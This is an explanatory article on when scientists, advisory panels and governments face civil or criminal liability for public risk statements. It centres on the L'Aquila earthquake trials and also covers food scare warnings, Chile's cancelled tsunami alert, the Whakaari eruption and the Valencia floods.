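# Legal exposure of scientists and governments for official risk statements

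## How an official risk statement can have legal consequences

An official risk statement is a public judgement about a danger, made in words or numbers by a government, a regulator or an official expert panel. Earthquake commissions, food agencies, cancer researchers and climate panels issue them, and some lead to court cases. In Italy, prosecutors charged seven members of an expert commission with manslaughter after an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila in 2009. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and mass litigation against the manufacturer Monsanto followed.

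The Italian advisers were tried for their own statements, and Italy's supreme court cleared six of the seven, as Physics Today reported in *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). The American plaintiffs sued Monsanto rather than IARC, and their lawyers showed juries IARC's classification of glyphosate as evidence against the company. In June 2026, when the US Supreme Court sided with Monsanto on warning labels, WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reported that tens of thousands of cases were still in the courts.

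### Speakers and statements

Suppose an inspector from a state agency finds water seeping out at the foot of an old earth dam above a village. The inspector could reassure residents that the dam is sound and they need do nothing, or warn them to leave until the owner lowers the water. The inspector could also classify the dam. American dam regulators call a dam "high hazard" when its failure would probably kill people, whatever the dam's condition. Or the inspector could state the probability of failure, such as one in fifty in any given year.

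The "high hazard" label is easy to misread because people use "hazard" and "risk" to mean the same thing in ordinary speech. In technical use, a hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is how likely and how severe that harm is at real exposure. IARC (2015) explained that its categories, which then ran from "carcinogenic" to "probably not carcinogenic", grade the weight of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, not how likely anyone is to get it. "Probably" therefore describes the evidence, but a juror who hears it without explanation may well take it to mean a patient's odds of getting cancer. Nine years later, IARC (2024) was still explaining the difference between hazard and risk, in an infographic that used tobacco smoking as the example.

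Legal exposure also depends on who makes the statement. Claimants usually sue a government scientist's employer rather than the scientist, according to *Scientific advice to government*, a 2014 note that Britain's Government Office for Science wrote for government scientists after the Italian convictions. Members of an advisory panel may come from a dozen institutions and agree with their joint text only broadly, which makes it harder to say whose judgement it is. A government acts under statute, often with protections that no private person has. A company's statement about its own product is not an official risk statement, but others often use official risk statements against companies.

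### Three directions of exposure

If the inspector chose to give a reassuring statement and the dam bursts eight months later, killing eleven villagers, the families may sue the inspector or the agency, and a prosecutor may open a manslaughter case. Any liability here would fall on the speaker for the statement. The seven Italians were in the speaker's position.

If an inspector warns an owner of a danger in writing and the owner does nothing, the victims' families can use the report as evidence of what the owner knew and when. An inspector who did the job properly will at worst have to testify. Families can also use such warnings as evidence against governments. In *Budayeva and others v Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had failed to protect the right to life, in a case over mudslides that killed eight residents of a mountain town. The authorities had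 known of the danger but had not repaired a damaged mud-retention dam or set up a working warning system.

The owner may also go after the inspector for the warning, with a defamation suit, a complaint to the agency or a demand for years of emails. Even if the owner wins nothing, responding can take up a year of the inspector's work. Something similar happened to Giampaolo Giuliani, who had been measuring radon gas near L'Aquila and urged people to flee their homes shortly before the earthquake. Eldred (2009), in *Prophet without honour*, relayed reports that the local authorities had complained to the police of scaremongering and that Giuliani had to take the predictions off the internet. A judge in Sulmona later dropped the criminal case. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the judge reasoned that the offence required that there be no danger, which could not be said given the radon readings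 and the tremors.

Giuliani did not speak for an official body, but official advisers also face such pressure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote in *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* that scientists who take part in policy-making are increasingly visible and "in many cases, increasingly vulnerable". One of its principles for a trustworthy advisory process is to define the legal role and potential liability of everyone involved before the work starts.

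### What a claimant or prosecutor has to prove

In English law, a negligence claim over the reassuring report and the eleven deaths would have to establish the elements set out by the Government Office for Science: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a kind of loss that courts compensate, a causal link between the breach and the loss, and foreseeability. Other legal systems organize these elements differently, but most of the same questions arise.

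A duty of care is a legal obligation to a particular person or group to take reasonable care not to harm them. English judges have looked for foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship between the parties (called proximity), and a reason to think a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court warned against applying these conditions as a checklist in every case, since earlier decisions often settle whether a duty exists. A dam inspector knows which village lies below the dam, so proximity looks easy to show. When an aircraft crashed after an inspector had passed it as airworthy, the Court of Appeal ruled for the injured claimant against the people who had certified it.

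Scientists who address the general public are much less exposed, because each listener's claim over a careless statement gets weaker as the audience grows. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council tested well water in Bangladesh for various poisons but not for arsenic, and a man who developed arsenic poisoning sued. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council owed him no duty of care because it had no control over or responsibility for Bangladesh's drinking water. The Government Office for Science also found it difficult to see how a weather forecaster could owe a duty to any one of the millions who hear a forecast.

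An inspector is in breach if their work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the same profession. Being wrong is not enough by itself. Following one respected body of opinion over another is not a breach if the opinion followed is logically defensible. If competent inspectors always measure the flow of a seep, and this one only glanced at it, the families can establish a breach.

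The families may still lose on causation, the requirement to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act or statement. This is often the hardest part of a case about words, because other people's decisions come between the report and the flood deaths. The families must show that a careful report would have led the owner to lower the reservoir, or the villagers to leave, in time. The agency's lawyers will look for evidence that the village ignored earlier warnings. In the L'Aquila appeal, the scientists' lawyers also argued that nobody had proved causation, as Scientific American reported in *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

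A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. English courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty existed and again when deciding which losses the defendant is liable for. Flooding below a leaking dam easily meets the test. The test excludes far-fetched dangers, but a danger need not be probable to be foreseeable, so an inspector who put the chance of a dam failing at one in fifty can hardly call the failure unforeseeable.

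In a civil suit, the claimant has to show that each point is more likely than not, while in a criminal trial the prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence leaves a court about 70 percent confident that the villagers would have left had the inspector warned them, the families win on that point in a civil suit, but a criminal court must acquit. These standards apply to the court's confidence about the facts of the case, not to the report's estimate of one chance in fifty, which was about the future. A report can therefore be good evidence even when the chance it gives is tiny.

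A criminal case also requires worse conduct. Criminal negligence means unintentionally causing harm through carelessness serious enough to be a crime. In England the offence is gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and the jury decides whether the conduct was bad enough, given the risk of death. Scottish courts consider the accused's attitude and require "an utter disregard" for the consequences. In either place, a hasty look at the seep would probably not be enough, but signing the report without visiting the dam might be.

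Immunity from legal process comes before all of these questions because it stops a court from hearing the case. The US government has broad immunity. Congress allows people to sue over the negligence of federal employees but makes an exception for "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve judgement and public policy. The exception applies even if an official abused the discretion. If the dam inspector worked for a US federal agency, a court would ask whether a rule prescribed what to do, such as measuring every seep. If no rule did, and the choice was of a kind that involves policy, the court would dismiss the suit against the government, however careless the inspection. The dam's private owner could not use this defence.

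### Understating and overstating a danger

An inspector can also overstate a danger. Suppose the agency orders the owner to drain the reservoir, and later tests show that the dam was sound. Nobody is hurt, but the owner has lost a year of electricity sales. English lawyers call this pure economic loss. English courts readily compensate physical injury, but they generally won't award damages for pure economic loss unless the parties had a special relationship. Manslaughter requires a death, so an adviser who overstates a danger faces little risk of prosecution, apart from unusual offences like the one Giuliani faced.

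The civil cases do not fit the principle neatly. An English food officer threatened to close a guesthouse unless its owners carried out works, 90 percent of which were unnecessary, and the court held the officer and the local council liable. In another case, a business lost money after a health and safety inspector took enforcement action against it, but it recovered nothing.

In the United States, the immunity rule can defeat such a claim whatever its merits. In June 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned consumers nationwide against certain raw red tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak. About a month later, investigators traced the bacteria to peppers from Mexico. Seaside Farm, a South Carolina grower, sued, claiming about $15 million in damage to its crop. The FDA had listed South Carolina among the states whose tomatoes had no link to the outbreak, but media reports and FDA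 officials' statements about the outbreak left this out. The appeal court upheld the dismissal of the suit without deciding whether the FDA had been careless. In *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Wilkinson (2016) explained why decisions about warnings are left to the agency: "Acting too soon or waiting too late each entail profound potential consequences."

German courts have been more willing to examine the warning itself. During a 2011 *E. coli* outbreak that killed 50 people, Hamburg health officials publicly named Spanish cucumbers as a likely source. Laboratories had found dangerous *E. coli* on the cucumbers, but it was not the outbreak strain, which investigators eventually traced to fenugreek sprouts. Spanish growers lost perhaps $200 million a week. A Hamburg court ruled that the city must compensate Frunet, a cooperative in Málaga (Food Safety News, 2015), and the dispute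 later ended in a settlement. Two farm businesses also sued the federal government over its advice to avoid salad during the outbreak. According to *2011 EHEC crisis*, by Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that defended the government, the Berlin appeal judges signalled that they would probably dismiss the claims because the official information had been objective and balanced, and both businesses withdrew. Naming a supplier on a mistaken inference seems to carry more legal risk than giving general advice, though the law is not settled. In 2023 the Munich appeal court, OLG München, held Bavaria liable for an undifferentiated warning about one firm's ham and sausages, but the following year Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, set that finding aside and ordered a new hearing.

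On paper, the law is thus harder on advisers who understate a danger than on those who overstate it, but advisers may not experience it that way. A food company hurt by an overstated warning knows it has lost money, can prove it from its accounts and can pay lawyers. People who stayed at home because of a reassuring report may be dead, and their relatives have to prove what the dead would otherwise have done.

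### Expert panels on AI

Expert panels now report on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote. They mostly describe the risks in words rather than probabilities. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a panel of 40 wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but the executive summary gives no probability for this. By contrast, experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths, between 2025 and 2030. Advocates of formal risk modelling want a likelihood for every scenario of harm so that regulators can compare scenarios.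 The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that such numbers may be only guesses, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed ways to express the uncertainty without relying on a single probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites expert warnings in arguing that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. If an official panel published a probability of catastrophe, courts might have to decide how the figure affected the legal position of the people who signed it, and of the developers and governments who read it and carried on.

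## The L'Aquila earthquake trials

### The tremors, the meeting and the interview

L'Aquila is the capital of Abruzzo, a mountainous region of central Italy where the 1703 earthquake was still the benchmark for a bad one. In December 2008 a seismic swarm, a long run of mostly small tremors, began in the town. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), a legal analysis of the case, reports about fifty tremors in January, at least sixty in February and more than a hundred in March. The strongest up to then, at magnitude 4.1, struck on the afternoon of 30 March 2009.

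By then residents were hearing from Giampaolo Giuliani, the technician with the radon detectors, that a strong earthquake was coming, and from the region's civil protection office that it expected no further shocks. No known method could have supported either statement. Guido Bertolaso, who ran the national Civil Protection Department, responded by sending members of the Major Risks Commission, the state's highest scientific advisory body on disasters, to meet in L'Aquila the next day. In a phone call to a local official, Bertolaso described the visit as a "media operation" to reassure the public and "shut up" the technician, according to Cartlidge (2015), *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*. Investigators had tapped the call, and it came out during the trial.

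Six of the seven future defendants were scientists or engineers: the volcanologist Franco Barberi, who was the commission's vice-president, the seismologists Enzo Boschi, Giulio Selvaggi and Claudio Eva, and the earthquake engineers Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce. The seventh, Bernardo De Bernardinis, was Bertolaso's deputy. *Motivazione*, the trial judge Marco Billi's written reasons for the verdict, reproduces the remarks that prosecutors held against them. The experts had called a strong shock like that of 1703 improbable in the short term, though they could not absolutely exclude it. They had also seen no reason to treat a series of small tremors as a sign that a big one was coming. Selvaggi later told the appeal court that the experts had shown a map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard.

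De Bernardinis made the most damaging statement in a television interview. Scientific American reported that a crew recorded it a few hours before the meeting and that it aired afterwards, so viewers could easily have taken it for the meeting's conclusion. De Bernardinis called the tremors normal for the area and, citing the scientific community, said "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". The message ended with what Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* called the infamous "glass of wine", to be drunk to dispel fear.

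The idea behind the discharge remark is that small tremors use up strain that would otherwise feed a large earthquake. Most seismologists reject this idea. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,000 shocks like that of 30 March to release the energy of one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. De Bernardinis did not correct the remark at the press conference after the meeting. According to Crispi, he added that nobody expected a shock stronger than those already felt.

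Two shocks of about magnitude 4 struck on the night of 5 April, at 22:48 and 00:39. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake hit at 03:32, killing 309 people, injuring about 1,600 and leaving tens of thousands homeless.

### Why the case concerned 29 deaths

The criminal case did not cover most of the 309 deaths. Buildings killed the victims, so prosecutors could blame an official statement only for the deaths of people who would otherwise have been outside.

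Some families in the area had passed down a rule that after a strong shock you leave the house, because a stronger one may follow. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's words had broken this habit. The events of that night seemed to confirm what he had led people to expect, since neither of the two evening shocks was stronger than the one on 30 March. In *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi*, an account of the case, the anthropologist Ciccozzi (2014) attributed these deaths to a combination of the earthquake, the collapse of the houses and the victims' belief in the "energy drain". Without that belief, Ciccozzi argued, they would have gone out.

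The indictment named 37 dead and five injured people. Over 31 hearings between September 2011 and October 2012, relatives and friends described what each victim used to do after a tremor, what they had heard on television and what they said that night. For each victim, the court asked whether they had found the message reassuring, whether it was decisive in their choice to stay, and whether they would still have been outside at 3:32 if they had gone out. According to the judgment's contents list, Billi found the causal link for 29 of the dead and four of the injured, but not for the other eight dead and the other injured person.

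This evidence is fragile because the witnesses were bereaved, many were also claiming damages, and they were reconstructing decisions that the dead may never have explained. But a family's habit of sleeping in the car after tremors is easier to establish than a dead person's reasons, because neighbours and relatives can confirm it from earlier occasions. The case for causation was therefore strongest where a person had always gone outside after tremors before 31 March and then stopped.

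### Billi's convictions

On 22 October 2012 Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He also barred them from public office for life and ordered millions of euros in compensation. His written reasons filled 943 pages. The Italian offence covers deaths caused by negligence, imprudence or lack of skill, so it is broader than gross negligence manslaughter in England.

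The indictment alleged that the defendants had made an "approximate, generic and ineffective" risk assessment and then given the public incomplete and contradictory information. The prosecution did not accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake. Judge Billi agreed that nobody could have predicted it, according to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013), but held that the defendants had ignored relevant studies and joined in a media operation to calm the town. The scientists remained free throughout the appeals, as Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, reported, but the story around the world became that Italy had jailed them for failing to predict an earthquake. An editorial in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, *The L'Aquila Seven* (2014), rejected the "science on trial" reading as inaccurate.

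Scientists still had grounds for alarm because of how Billi defined the experts' duty. Italian law distinguishes breaking a specific written rule from general carelessness. Billi found specific rules in the 1992 civil protection law, which describes forecasting as identifying likely risk scenarios and lists informing the population among the means of prevention. He held that the experts had broken these rules by analysing the risk superficially, and that they should have foreseen the risk of an earthquake, not the earthquake itself.

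Many Italian criminal lawyers attacked this step. Crispi, summarizing their objection, asked how anyone who could not foresee a shock could foresee its damage or choose measures against it. That objection would also rule out building codes, which rest on knowing what damage a shock could do without knowing when it will come. Billi's judgment has long sections on the facts that make this possible, the town's seismic history and the weakness of its buildings. The real difficulty is that those facts were as true in 2005 as in March 2009. They show that L'Aquila was a dangerous place to live, as the scientists' map also showed, but not what an adviser should have concluded about that particular week.

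A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Billi measured the experts' work against the wording of the statute without appointing independent seismologists to say what was scientifically possible in 2009. One critic called it a trial of science without the science. Billi also judged the seven as a group, which made a structural engineer responsible for what a seismologist had said and both of them responsible for De Bernardinis's conduct.

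To establish causation, Italian courts first require a general rule that connects the type of act to the type of result, and then ask whether the connection held in the case at hand. The rule may come from science or, where science has none, from common experience. The prosecution's anthropologist proposed the theory of "social representations", which holds that people form a shared picture of a danger from what authoritative institutions tell them and then act on it. Billi accepted this as a scientific law, with rules of common sense as a fallback. The defence replied that the victims were adults who made up their own minds, and that their choice broke the causal link between the statements and the deaths. Billi answered that a choice based on incomplete and untrue information is not really free. Crispi and others argued that this confused fault with cause, because a true statement can keep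 people at home as effectively as a false one. In their view, the falsity of a message helps show whether the speaker was careless, but not whether the message influenced the listener.

Billi made little distinction between giving advice and informing the public. Because officials had called the meeting to give citizens reliable information, he treated the discussion there and the televised messages as parts of one act, and attributed De Bernardinis's interview to the whole commission. He considered the defendants' guilt worse because of their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*.

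### The appeal of 2014

On 10 November 2014 three judges in L'Aquila, headed by Fabrizia Francabandera, acquitted the six scientists. They convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the 29 deaths, cleared him over the other 16, and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. In their 389-page judgment, they called Billi's reasoning "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*).

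The appeal judges held that the 1992 law describes the tasks of civil protection but does not tell scientists how to perform an analysis, so the experts could not have broken it. The only remaining question was whether each expert had been careless by the standards of seismology at the time. The court found no evidence that they could have evaluated the swarm differently, and so found no fault in what they said to one another.

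The judges then held that the gathering on 31 March was informal and not a proper session of the commission. The experts were responsible for advising the Civil Protection Department, which was responsible for informing the public. Whether the experts understood their role that way is disputed. The appeal court found nothing about communication in the summons they received, but *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, which defends Billi's verdict, states that the official letter put advice on how to warn the population on the agenda. If it did, the experts' role was closer to informing the public than the acquittal implies.

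Anyone who spoke to the public still had to speak carefully. One of the experts had also given television interviews, but had said only that earthquakes cannot be predicted, and no witness mentioned those interviews as a reason for staying home. De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, had offered scientific judgements before hearing the experts and had told people they were safe with no basis for it. The court said a careful official would have listened to the meeting first, then issued a statement reporting what the experts had said.

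The acquittal left De Bernardinis as the only defendant held responsible. At the first trial, as Science in the net noted, the prosecutor had eventually described him as a "victim" of the seismologists' superficial analysis.

The appeal judges applied a stricter method to causation but still found that official reassurance had changed some victims' behaviour. They rejected the theory of social representations because nobody had tested it, measured its error rate or published it in a form that others could check. They relied instead on a rule of experience that people generally adjust their behaviour to what the authorities tell them about a danger, especially when the authorities invoke science. They then looked for proof that each victim used to go outside, had heard De Bernardinis's words, had understood them as reassuring and had changed habits as a result. They found that proof in 13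 cases and had a reasonable doubt in the others.

Not all seismologists welcomed the appeal judgment that cleared their colleagues. The judges, who faulted Billi for neglecting the science, wrote that there had been no reason to think the swarm had raised the risk of a major earthquake, and that scientists began taking the triggering of large shocks by small ones seriously only after L'Aquila. Francesco Mulargia, a Bologna seismologist then on the Major Risks Commission, told Cartlidge that it was "scientifically false" to say a cluster does not change the probability of a big event.

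### The Court of Cassation

Prosecutors and families appealed the acquittals to the Court of Cassation in Rome, which rules only on points of law. The court's prosecutor, Giuseppina Fodaroni, argued against the appeals. She said the experts' message, that the chance of a major earthquake had neither risen nor fallen, was "neutral" and should have made De Bernardinis more cautious. On 20 November 2015, after ten hours of deliberation, five judges upheld the acquittals and the one conviction.

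The court published its reasons on 24 March 2016. Cavallo (2016), in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, quoted the passage that matters most to advisers. The court wrote that scientific inquiry must be entirely free, and that a scientist's social responsibility begins when the results of the work become public. But it considered a civil protection body that informs people about a danger to be doing operational work, just as when it sends out rescue teams. Such a body must therefore be open and scientifically correct, and use language that people cannot misread.

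Legal exposure therefore depends on whether a statement is made in private deliberation or to the public, not on whether the speaker is a scientist or an official. A scientist who goes on television can be exposed too. This distinction protects mistaken and half-formed opinions voiced in a closed meeting, but it offers much less protection to panels whose entire output is a published report.

The court also accepted that a statement can legally cause a death by influencing the listener's thinking, even when the speaker intended no harm. To convict, a judge must first establish a general pattern in how people behave, then find evidence that it operated in the individual case. Neither a statement's tendency to mislead people nor one family's story is enough on its own.

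Cavallo, a former researcher who favoured the defence, objected that any regularity short of certainty leaves a doubt, and that any doubt requires acquittal. Almost no circumstantial case could succeed by that test. The lawyers' objection on foreseeability deserves more weight. The courts showed convincingly that De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people would feel reassured. To show that the deaths were also foreseeable, they relied on the fact that nobody could have excluded a strong earthquake. Crispi pointed out that nobody can exclude an event that nobody can predict, so this reasoning makes every such event foreseeable. But De Bernardinis was convicted for telling people in a high-hazard town that there was no danger, not for staying silent about a remote possibility. People then died from the danger the official had denied.

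Some critics also argued that an attentive viewer would have noticed that the speaker worked in operations and that the commission had not yet met. This argument is much weaker because the statement was broadcast after the meeting.

In this ruling, the court accepted limits on the scale of disaster that an official must anticipate. After the fatal landslides at Sarno in 1998, the same court had expected officials to plan for the most destructive outcome imaginable. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), Domenico Notaro welcomed the change but doubted that it would be enough, because the court still treated a concrete possibility of harm as sufficient for fault even where the science was unsettled.

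Billi was not persuaded. According to Cavallo, the judge said in an interview before publishing his reasons that he would write the same judgment a thousand times over.

### What a number could have told the town

The case against the scientists relied partly on a published probability. In 1995 Boschi and two colleagues, including Mulargia, published a forecast of where larger earthquakes were likely to strike in Italy. It put the chance of a major earthquake near L'Aquila by 2015 at or near certainty, and Billi relied on it. At first this seems very damaging, because Boschi later attended a meeting at which a strong shock was called improbable in the short term.

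The long-term forecast does not show that the experts' short-term view was wrong. In March 2009 about six years of the forecast period remained, or roughly 300 weeks. Even if an earthquake had been certain in that time and equally likely each week, the chance in any one week would have been about one in 300. A forecast like this is a strong reason to reinforce schools and hospitals, but it gives a family almost no help in deciding where to sleep on a given night.

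Mulargia's rule of thumb was that "ninety-nine times out of 100" a swarm does not lead to a major earthquake. Suppose that the remaining one percent applied to the week after the shock of 30 March, which is a generous assumption because swarms can last for months. If L'Aquila could otherwise expect a major earthquake about once in 300 years, or 15,600 weeks, the swarm would have raised the chance for that week about 150-fold, from about 0.006 percent to 1 percent.

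| Assumption | Chance of a major earthquake in one week |
|---|---|
| One every 300 years, no swarm | about 1 in 15,600 |
| Certain within six years, evenly spread | about 1 in 300 |
| One percent after a swarm | 1 in 100 |

These figures are illustrations, not reconstructions of what a forecasting model would have produced in 2009, but they show how each side could feel that the facts supported it. An expert who said that a large earthquake was unlikely was right, since the odds against one were 99 to one, and a resident who felt that the danger had grown was also right, since it had risen by a factor of perhaps 150. Only De Bernardinis's statement that the tremors were a good sign has no support in the figures.

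Debate about the case often conflates two decisions, whether to evacuate the town and whether to spend a night outside. L'Aquila had about 70,000 inhabitants. If a major earthquake would kill around 300 of them and had a one percent chance of happening that week, each resident's risk of dying in it was a little under one in 20,000. Evacuating the whole town indefinitely for that risk would be hard to justify, and 99 in 100 such evacuations would look like false alarms. Spending one cold night in a car after two strong shocks is a minor hardship. The people of L'Aquila had decided to do this for themselves, without a probability, and the victims in the case were people who had stopped doing it.

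A short, honest statement on 31 March could have told residents that a strong earthquake that week was unlikely, that the tremors made one more likely than usual, that nobody could rule one out, and that people who normally went outside after a strong shock should keep doing so. The experts knew most of this, though they would not all have agreed that the tremors raised the risk, and the advice about going outside required somebody to consider what residents did at night.

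### The families' case

The families felt that the scientists' acquittal ignored what had happened. Officials had called a meeting to calm people down. A false and comforting theory was circulating that day, and according to the prosecution, the experts said nothing when asked for their opinion of it. Romolo Como, who led the prosecution's appeal, demanded to know why nobody had jumped up to explain that it was nonsense. The appeal judges held that the experts could not be held responsible for something they had never discussed, but Billi, the trial judge, had found that Barberi raised the idea at the meeting. That factual disagreement matters more to the moral case against the six than most of the legal argument.

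Maurizio Cora, who lost his wife and two daughters, told Cartlidge, "If they had said there was a risk they would have done their job." After the appeal verdict, people inside and outside the courtroom shouted "shame", and some said that the state had acquitted itself.

The courts' solution leaves a gap, because the scientists had no legal duty to make sure the town understood the risk, and the official who had that duty lacked their knowledge of earthquakes. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal verdict was an appropriate criminal outcome because the scientists' analysis had been technically correct, but she told Physics World that scientists must take responsibility for how others communicate their information. Other seismologists worried more that fear of prosecution would discourage honest advice.

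The families also pursued Bertolaso, but nobody above De Bernardinis was convicted. Prosecutors twice asked to drop the Bertolaso investigation, the families objected each time, and the region's chief prosecutor's office then took it over and brought it to trial. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported that a L'Aquila judge acquitted him on 30 September 2016.

### The civil suits

More than fifty of the civil claimants in the criminal trial had also sought damages from the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the Italian prime minister's office. The appeal reduced its liability. Cavallo explained that the state was liable for failing to supervise De Bernardinis, but not for anything the six experts had done. Families of the 16 victims whose deaths had no proven causal link lost their compensation, and the Court of Cassation rejected their appeals.

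Later suits went worse for the families than the criminal case might have led them to expect. In 2022 a L'Aquila judge, Monica Croci, ruled on the collapse of a six-storey block in Via Campo di Fossa, where 29 people died. These are not the same 29 victims as in the criminal trial, though the two groups overlap. According to VelvetMag (2022), Croci assigned 40 percent of the blame to the builder's heirs, 15 percent each to the interior and infrastructure ministries, and 30 percent to the victims, reasoning that it had been imprudent of them not to leave after the second shock that night.

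Ilaria Rambaldi, a 25-year-old student, died in that building. Billi had counted her among the 29 people whom official reassurance had kept indoors. Her mother, the lawyer Maria Grazia Piccinini, questioned the basis for the finding of shared fault, when even the Court of Cassation had confirmed a commission member's conviction.

In the most recent reported ruling, in July 2024, the L'Aquila appeal court upheld the dismissal of a suit by the families of seven students against the Presidency of the Council of Ministers. Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L'AQUILA/ “Condotta incauta” dormire in casa* reported that the court described the students' decision to stay inside as incautious conduct. The judges attributed the deaths to the students' own choices and not to the commission's meeting, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*, and the families had to pay almost €14,000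 in legal costs.

Civil claims are normally easier to prove because the standard of proof is lower. But the criminal courts had already found no liability for the meeting, so a family needed evidence that De Bernardinis's words had influenced its own relative. Without it, the old custom of going outside counted against the victim. In the criminal case, the custom had been evidence of what victims would have done if nobody had reassured them, but civil judges treated going outside as what a prudent person should have done anyway.

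## Prosecutions over late, weak or missing warnings

The Italian courts convicted De Bernardinis for something he said on television. After most disasters, people complain instead that officials said nothing or spoke too late, and silence is harder to prosecute. In Spain, Italy and many other countries, a person who fails to prevent a death is criminally responsible for it only if they had a legal duty to prevent it. Spanish and Italian lawyers call someone with this duty a guarantor. A lifeguard is the guarantor of the swimmers on a beach, but a sunbather who swims well is not.

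### Chile's cancelled tsunami alert

At 3:34 a.m. on 27 February 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off central Chile. The navy's hydrographic service, SHOA, was responsible for judging whether an earthquake would cause a tsunami. It issued an alert, then cancelled it before dawn, while large waves were still on their way to parts of the coast. ONEMI, the national emergency office, did not order an evacuation, and President Michelle Bachelet said publicly that there was no danger of a tsunami. The waves killed more than 150 people.

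Prosecutors charged SHOA officers, ONEMI's former director Carmen Fernández and some of her staff, and the former deputy interior minister Patricio Rosende with negligent homicide. They did not charge Bachelet. The case never reached a verdict. In 2016 a court approved a conditional suspension, which ends a Chilean prosecution if the defendants meet agreed terms. The terms included payments to victims' families.

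The SHOA officers' position resembled that of the L'Aquila scientists, since the failure began with a technical judgement. But Chile had made the service responsible for raising the alarm as well as for reading the instruments, so its officers could not say that they had only given advice. A mistaken tsunami assessment is also easier to fault than a mistaken earthquake forecast, because the earthquake has already happened, tide gauges can show whether a wave is coming, and walking uphill as a precaution takes people a few hours.

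### The Whakaari eruption

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano off New Zealand's North Island that tourists used to visit by boat and helicopter. On 18 November 2019, GNS Science, the state research institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, raised Whakaari's alert level from 1 to 2, the highest level short of an eruption. The tours continued, and on 9 December the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island, 22 of whom died.

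After the 2019 eruption of Whakaari/White Island in New Zealand, the workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, charged ten organisations and three individuals, including the island's owners, tour operators, GNS Science and the National Emergency Management Agency. It used workplace safety law, under which an organisation commits an offence if it fails to take reasonably practicable steps to keep people safe. WorkSafe therefore did not have to prove that any one failing had caused a death, which was the main issue in the L'Aquila case. The penalties are much lighter, though, and an organisation faces only a fine.

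A judge dismissed the charge against the emergency agency before trial in 2022, ruling that the duty in question covered dangers created by an organisation's own work, not the agency's role in informing the public about a volcano. GNS Science pleaded guilty in 2023 to not doing enough to make sure that the helicopter pilots it hired to fly its staff to the island knew the risks, and the court fined it NZ$54,000. The offence did not concern the alert level that GNS Science had published for the public.

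The institute's legal trouble thus came from being an employer and a customer. It was sending particular people to a dangerous place, as a mining company might, and it knew more about the danger than they did. The case against the company through which the owners licensed the tours also depended on who controlled what. A court convicted the company in 2023, but the High Court quashed the conviction in 2025 because granting access to the island did not amount to managing the work done there.

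### The Valencia floods

On 29 October 2024, about a year's rain fell in a few hours on parts of the Spanish province of Valencia. Aemet, the state weather agency, had issued a red warning, its most serious, at about eight that morning. Water ran down ravines into towns, including some where it was not raining. The regional government sent an alert to mobile phones at 20:11, when the flood had already reached many towns. Diari La Veu del País Valencià's *DANA* (2026), named after the Spanish acronym for the type of storm, put the official death toll at 232.

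Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, an investigating judge in the flooded town of Catarroja, is examining possible offences of negligent homicide and injury. In March 2025 she named as suspects Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister for justice and the interior, and Emilio Argüeso, who had been the senior emergencies official under her. The judge described the alert as "late and erroneous", according to ARA's *The DANA judge indicts the former Minister of the Interior*, and rejected the idea that the storm had been unforeseen. The University of Valencia had cancelled all its activities because of the forecast. "The problem doesn't lie in the absence of information," Reuters quoted her as writing. In her view, officials had ignored the information, failed to understand it or failed to make the decisions it called for.

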